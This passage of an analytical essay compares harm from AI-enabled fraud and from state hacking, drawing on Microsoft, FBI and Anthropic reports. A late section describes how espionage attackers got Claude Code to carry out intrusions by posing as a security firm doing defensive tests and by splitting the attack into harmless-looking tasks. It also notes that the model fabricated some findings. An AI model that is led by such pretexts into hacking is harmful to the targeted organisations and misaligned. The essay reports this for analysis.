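The newer *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI-written emails with spear phishing that criminals had actually used, taken from an industry database. This is a harder test for the AI than a comparison with toned-down spam. Each participant saw three phishing emails of one kind, mixed with two harmless ones, and rated how suspicious they seemed. The study did not measure clicks, because sending such emails to the people they target raises serious ethical concerns. Its ratings therefore can't update the 54%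 figure, and they are even less informative about losses.

### Business email compromise

The best figures on harm in the case for fraud are for business email compromise. In its 2025 report, Microsoft said this type of fraud made up only 2% of the threats it observed but 21% of attack outcomes, ahead of ransomware at 16%. The share of outcomes is the better guide to harm, because the count of threats includes many attempts that fail.

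The attack usually starts when a criminal steals an account by phishing or guessing the password. The criminal sets up rules that redirect or hide incoming mail, may register a new multifactor authentication method to keep control, and then joins an existing email conversation. A request to pay an invoice into a new bank account is then convincing because it comes from the right address in the middle of a real exchange.

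That is also why this is weak evidence about AI. The stolen account supplies most of the credibility. AI could help the intruder read through the mailbox or imitate the owner's style, and Microsoft warns that a deepfake of a trusted person can lead to this kind of fraud. But all four groups that Microsoft profiles were active by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and one had been active since 2017. The tactics Microsoft lists for them include rented phishing services, web domains from ordinary providers such as GoDaddy, and recruits who launder the money, but not AI.

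The profiles support the claim about who gets hurt. The victims include small and medium businesses in the United States, Canada and Britain, and American construction, real-estate and law firms. Not every case is about money, though, and almost half of the business email compromise that Microsoft recorded from January to June 2025 was in research and academia.

More recent counts do not show a lasting surge in business email compromise, so they are not yet evidence that AI is making this fraud more common. SQ Magazine reports that Microsoft detected 10.7 million such attacks in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every 780 phishing threats. In the second quarter, Microsoft saw activity largely return to historical norms.

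### Phishing and phone calls in 2026

Phishing as a whole became less frequent in the first half of 2026. Microsoft detected 2.9 billion email threats in January and 2.4 billion in June, about a sixth fewer, while AI models kept improving. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) then describes a sharp rise at the end of September. Neither change is strong evidence about AI's effect on phishing. Sending a million identical emails was already nearly free, so AI does little to make sending them cheaper. It saves criminals the work of tailoring emails, which a count of emails doesn't measure.

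Phone calls may offer better evidence of a change. By the end of June 2026, weekly malicious call attempts through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Scam calls used to need a person on the line for every victim, and synthetic voices could remove that limit. But Microsoft attributed the growth to attackers moving to workplace channels that people trust more than email. It also saw no sign of AI in the calls made by Storm-1811, so the rise is consistent with AI spreading phone fraud but doesn't confirm it.

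In October 2026, Microsoft still said that attackers heavily exploit people to get into organisations. It said that phishing, impersonation and ClickFix remained effective while AI changed their speed, scale and personalisation. Its key figures for the year include the number of business email impersonation attacks and the share of voice phishing attacks that kept the victim on the line long enough for the manipulation to begin. They do not include the amount of money lost or a new total for blocked fraud.

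Fraud has also become less prominent in the Digital Defense Report. It had its own chapter in 2025, starting on page 32, but no main chapter in the 2026 edition is about it. Microsoft (2026) mentions fraud networks as one part of a criminal economy that also includes ransomware operators and sellers of stolen access, and expects AI to help that economy grow. Its 2026 leaflet still used the old USD 4 billion figure, the best-known number in the case for fraud, which covers a period that ended in April 2025. The strongest evidence about state hackers' use of AI is more recent, dating from the autumn of 2025 and later.

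## Where the two cases part, and what the figures can settle

Microsoft came closest to a ranking in its 2025 Digital Defense Report, where the fourth takeaway is "Most attacks are for money, not espionage". It based this on incidents with a known motive, of which more than half were driven by extortion or ransom and 4% by espionage alone. In the blog post that launched the report, Microsoft called criminals the biggest threat "by volume" but warned that state actors remained a serious threat and were expanding their operations.

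Other Microsoft summaries of the same edition are less careful. In one, Microsoft calls financially motivated criminals "the primary threat" because they drive most incidents, which assumes that the most common threat is the most important. In a version for northern Europe, Microsoft says today's attackers are primarily opportunistic criminals and "not state-sponsored actors". That version also puts espionage at 4% but omits the word "solely", which changes the meaning because the original figure excludes attackers who had other motives besides espionage.

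The ten takeaways of the 2026 edition contain no such statement. Microsoft now puts AI first because it makes attacks faster, cheaper and more autonomous. Its key figures for the year do not cover motive. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, also leads with the speed of attacks. Microsoft's opening statement describes state hackers and then criminals without ranking them. The 2025 split by motive therefore remains the main evidence for a ranking. It covers the year to June 2025, so it predates the AI-run espionage campaign of that autumn and the release of ARTEX.

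### A hundred engagements

Out of every 100 incident response engagements, Microsoft identified the motive as data theft in 37, extortion in 33, and destruction or human-operated ransomware in 19. In human-operated ransomware, a person works through the network before locking the files. Another 7 engagements involved attackers building infrastructure, which can mean using the victim's machines to attack somebody else. Espionage was the only motive in the remaining 4.

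Microsoft's 52% is the sum of the 33 and the 19. Comparing it with the 4 leaves out 44 cases, including the 37 data thefts, which are the largest group. The label "data theft" fits both a thief who copies a customer database to sell it and a spy who copies the same database to find out where a dissident lives.

The 19 are also uncertain, because the group would include a state that wipes a rival's servers as well as a gang that locks them for ransom. Microsoft saw attackers deploy ransomware in 8% of engagements. If that percentage refers to the same hundred cases, at least 11 of the 19 involved no deployed ransomware. Most of those were probably ransom attempts that somebody stopped in time, but some could have been sabotage.

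The table shows how far the comparison moves under different assumptions.

| Assumption | For money | For a state's purposes | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's published comparison | 52 | 4 | 44 |
| All 37 data thefts were for money | 89 | 4 | 7 |
| All 37 were espionage | 52 | 41 | 7 |
| All 37 were espionage and 6 of the 19 were state sabotage | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| All 37 were espionage and 11 of the 19 were state sabotage | 41 | 52 | 7 |

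Attacks for money would still outnumber espionage even if every data theft were espionage. Reversing the order takes a second unlikely assumption, that at least 6 of the 19 were sabotage by states. Microsoft also wrote that financial gain drives data theft more than intelligence gathering does. That remark covers the 80% of incidents in which attackers sought data, a much larger group than the 37, so it doesn't show how the 37 divide. But stolen passwords and personal records sell easily, so it would be strange if criminals accounted for few of these cases. Criminals probably attacked more of the organisations that called Microsoft for help than spies did, but how many more is unknown, and the 13 to 1 ratio that the headline figures suggest is only one possibility.

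Microsoft's ranking of the sectors most affected by threats in the first half of 2025 gives some reason to expect more state activity than 4%. Government and information technology came first with 17% each, followed by research and academia at 11% and non-governmental organisations at 8%. Financial services had 4%. Spies have obvious reasons to attack the first four, but Microsoft points out that criminals do too, since many public bodies hold personal data on old systems with few staff to protect them. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence of state activity.

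A bigger problem is that the split doesn't measure fraud. Incident response cases leave out consumers, and none of the five motives is payment fraud. A criminal who diverts an invoice by email might be counted under data theft or not at all. Microsoft also doesn't divide the cases by whether the attacker used AI, and the chart gives percentages without the number of engagements behind them. The split supports a claim that crime outnumbers pure espionage in one company's casework, but not that AI-enabled fraud outnumbers AI-enabled state hacking.

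### North Korea's remote workers

Jasper Sleet, the North Korean remote-worker operation, is a state scheme that earns money by fraud, and AI is involved at almost every step.

Microsoft found that Jasper Sleet first invented job applicants by asking AI platforms for lists of names that suit a particular culture and for matching email address formats. It also used the platforms to extract the skills employers wanted from job advertisements, so that it could tailor an identity to each post. Its workers used the application Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for their résumés. In interviews, they used voice-changing software to hide their accents.

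AI then helps the worker keep the job. It translates messages, drafts replies to colleagues, answers technical questions and writes code. It also keeps the worker's tone consistent across email and chat to avoid suspicion. Honest employees use the same tools for much of this, so a company would find it hard to detect the fraud from the AI use alone.

According to Microsoft, thousands of these workers have applied for jobs around the world, and they send their salaries to the North Korean government. Some turned to extortion when their employers found them out. Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with these schemes, but one worker may use many accounts, so that number doesn't show how many workers there are.

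In the split by motive, the same worker could be classified differently depending on what they did. Threatening to publish the employer's files would probably count as extortion, quietly copying them would count as data theft, and only drawing a salary would not fit any category.

The loss is just as hard to measure. The employer gets some work for the salary it pays, perhaps good work, so the salary is not a total loss, unlike a payment to a fake shop. But the employer has also given an agent of a hostile government a login to its systems. The money goes to the North Korean state, which can use it to do harm that won't appear in any employer's accounts.

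This case matters more than its size might suggest because it is the best-documented AI-enabled fraud in Microsoft's reporting. Microsoft names the group and describes its tools and the kinds of requests its people made, which it doesn't do for the fake shops and fake recruiters. The method is job fraud even when the case is cited as evidence of the danger from states, so an argument that fraud is the larger harm loses this evidence if it leaves out state actors. The classification hardly matters to an employer, because verifying an applicant's identity works equally well against a swindler and a North Korean agent.

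### Many small harms or a few severe ones

Among cases that are clearly either crime or state hacking, which does the larger harm depends largely on how to weigh number against severity. Those who rank fraud as the larger harm can reply that criminals cause severe harm too. Microsoft reports that attacks on hospitals and local governments in the year to June 2025 delayed emergency medical care, cancelled school classes and halted transport. Ransomware gangs choose such targets because a hospital that can't open its records may have little choice but to pay.

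That is a good reply about crime in general, but it adds little to the argument that fraud is the larger present harm, because locking a hospital's files is extortion. AI-enabled fraud may have supplied the stolen password, though Microsoft doesn't say it did in these cases. The argument for fraud therefore still has to rest mainly on the sum of many smaller losses.

Much of the severe harm from state hackers is potential. Three Iranian state groups recently attacked shipping and logistics firms in Europe and the Persian Gulf to gain lasting access to commercial data. Microsoft thought this raised the possibility that Iran was preparing to interfere with commercial shipping. If Iran did so in a crisis, the damage could exceed that of many fake shops. So far the known harm is stolen data and the cost of removing the intruders, and Microsoft doesn't connect the attacks with AI.

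A reasonable way to compare state hacking with fraud is to multiply the chance of a disastrous state attack by its cost, then compare the result with yearly losses from fraud. Microsoft provides neither the chance nor the cost. Two people who agree about everything in Microsoft's data will still reach different answers if they disagree about whether a major state attack on infrastructure is likely within a few years.

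### Attempts and losses

Yearly losses from fraud are at least partly known from a source outside Microsoft. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime, mostly in the United States. For 2024 it recorded USD 16.6 billion in losses from about 860,000 complaints. Roughly USD 13.7 billion of this was lost to fraud that used the internet. Investment fraud accounted for about USD 6.6 billion, and business email compromise for nearly USD 2.8 billion across some 21,000 complaints, or about USD 129,000 each.

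These figures count losses, so they are much better evidence of harm than the USD 4 billion of attempts that Microsoft blocked. They show very large losses from successful fraud, even though they cover only one country and many victims never complain. Business email compromise accounted for about one in forty complaints but about a sixth of the losses.

The comparison with extortion needs more care because the FBI's 2024 figure for ransomware losses, only about USD 12 million, leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no amount. A hospital could therefore spend a month rebuilding its systems and add almost nothing to the total.

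State hacking has no equivalent total. The best argument for ranking it as the larger harm is that its losses could be high even though no one has totaled them. The best reply is that they could also be low, and that a security budget has to start from something. Fraud is clearly ahead on measured losses, because no one has measured the harm from state hacking in money at this scale.

But the FBI sorted its 2024 loss totals by type of crime, not by whether the criminal used AI. The totals show that fraud is a very large harm, but not how much of that harm is due to AI.

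### How much AI added

The FBI's earlier totals offer a rough check on AI's contribution to fraud. Reported losses more than doubled from about USD 4.2 billion in 2020 to USD 10.3 billion in 2022, before criminals had easy access to LLMs. ChatGPT appeared only in the last month of that period. Losses then grew by about 60%, to USD 16.6 billion in 2024. AI may still have added to losses, since growth might have slowed further without it, but nobody can credit AI with the whole increase.

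Microsoft's statements about AI's effect also vary. In its summary of the 2025 edition, Microsoft says AI-driven phishing is three times as effective as traditional campaigns, while the click rates in the full report imply four and a half times. On a Microsoft podcast (2025), guest Crane Hassold counted attackers' use of AI among the year's most interesting developments, but also spoke of a "boogeyman of AI" that people treat as a silver bullet.

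There is still a good argument that AI adds more to fraud than to spying. Microsoft observed that AI's value in speeding up work is especially clear in operations that probably aim to make money, because greater efficiency directly increases their scale. A worker who can maintain three false identities instead of one may earn three salaries, while an intelligence service doesn't necessarily learn three times as much from three times as many stolen documents.

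The best evidence on the other side is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November. The attackers used the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The model surveyed the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

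Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion, for instance to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking in. This is well beyond any use of AI by state hackers that Microsoft had described by then. The estimate also comes much closer than any of Microsoft's counts to measuring what AI contributed, because Anthropic could see the requests and the model's actions.

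The share of the work done by AI doesn't measure the harm it added, though. The attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. A large intelligence service could probably have attacked thirty organisations with human staff. AI saved labour, and the harm it added depends on whether the group used the time saved to attack targets it would otherwise have left alone, or just needed fewer people to attack the same ones.

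The same doubt applies to criminals. In the AI-run intrusions that Microsoft has seen since the first automated ransomware case of July 2026, the attackers consistently got in through internet-facing services with known flaws. Ordinary patching would have closed those openings to both human and AI attackers. AI made the attacks cheaper, but someone might well have exploited the same flaws without it.

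### Present harm and future danger

Some of the disagreement is about dates. In the introduction to its 2025 edition, Microsoft wrote that autonomous malware and AI agents "are now capable" of adapting their tactics as they go. Five months later, it reported only early experiments with agents and no use at scale. These statements are compatible because the first is about what the technology can do and the second is about what Microsoft had seen attackers do with it, but only observed use can count as present harm.

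Microsoft's forecasts have also changed. In 2025 it ranked AI-enhanced social engineering first among five emerging threats for the following year, ahead of attacks through suppliers. That ranking did not point only to fraud, because spies also deceive people, but fraud depends more on deception. Its 2026 forecast put technical intrusions first. These suit well-resourced state groups, though ransomware gangs use them too.

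Pre-positioning is a sound reason to spend money on defence against states, because a budget based on past losses will have gone to the wrong place by the time the intruders act. But it isn't evidence that states are causing the larger harm now. Hidden access does some harm already, because a government that suspects intruders are in its networks may have to replace equipment or act more cautiously towards a rival. That harm belongs in the comparison if anyone can estimate it.

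### The data that would decide it

Microsoft could answer part of the question from cases it already has. For each incident response engagement, it could record who the attacker was, what kind of harm followed, what it cost the victim, and whether the evidence of AI use was firm, suggestive or absent. It could then publish the number of cases in each combination. A North Korean worker would appear once, as a state actor who committed fraud. Readers could group the cases as they liked and would no longer have to guess about the 37 data thefts.

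That would still leave out consumers. A random survey of the public could ask people, including those who never reported a fraud, what they lost to fraud in the past year and how the criminal reached them. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or message was generated by AI, so investigators would have to examine a sample of the scams, ideally with records seized from the criminals.

To measure what AI added, researchers would need to compare the same groups before and after they adopted it. They would need to know how many jobs each Jasper Sleet worker held and how much each earned, and how much money a fraud ring stole per member. A group that stole the same amount with half as many people would have gained from AI without doing more harm.

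The answer could depend heavily on AI's share of the losses. If AI accounted for 5% of the losses reported to the FBI for 2024, that would be about USD 830 million, and one badly timed theft of military secrets might outweigh it. If AI accounted for a third, the figure would be about USD 5.5 billion a year from complaints to one agency alone, and state hackers would have to cause several such disasters, or one exceptional one, to be the larger harm.

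Governments hold most of the evidence about state hacking. After a serious breach, they usually try to find out what the intruder took and which systems they must replace. They could publish the costs in broad ranges after a delay, and say whether AI helped the intruder reach something that earlier attempts had not.
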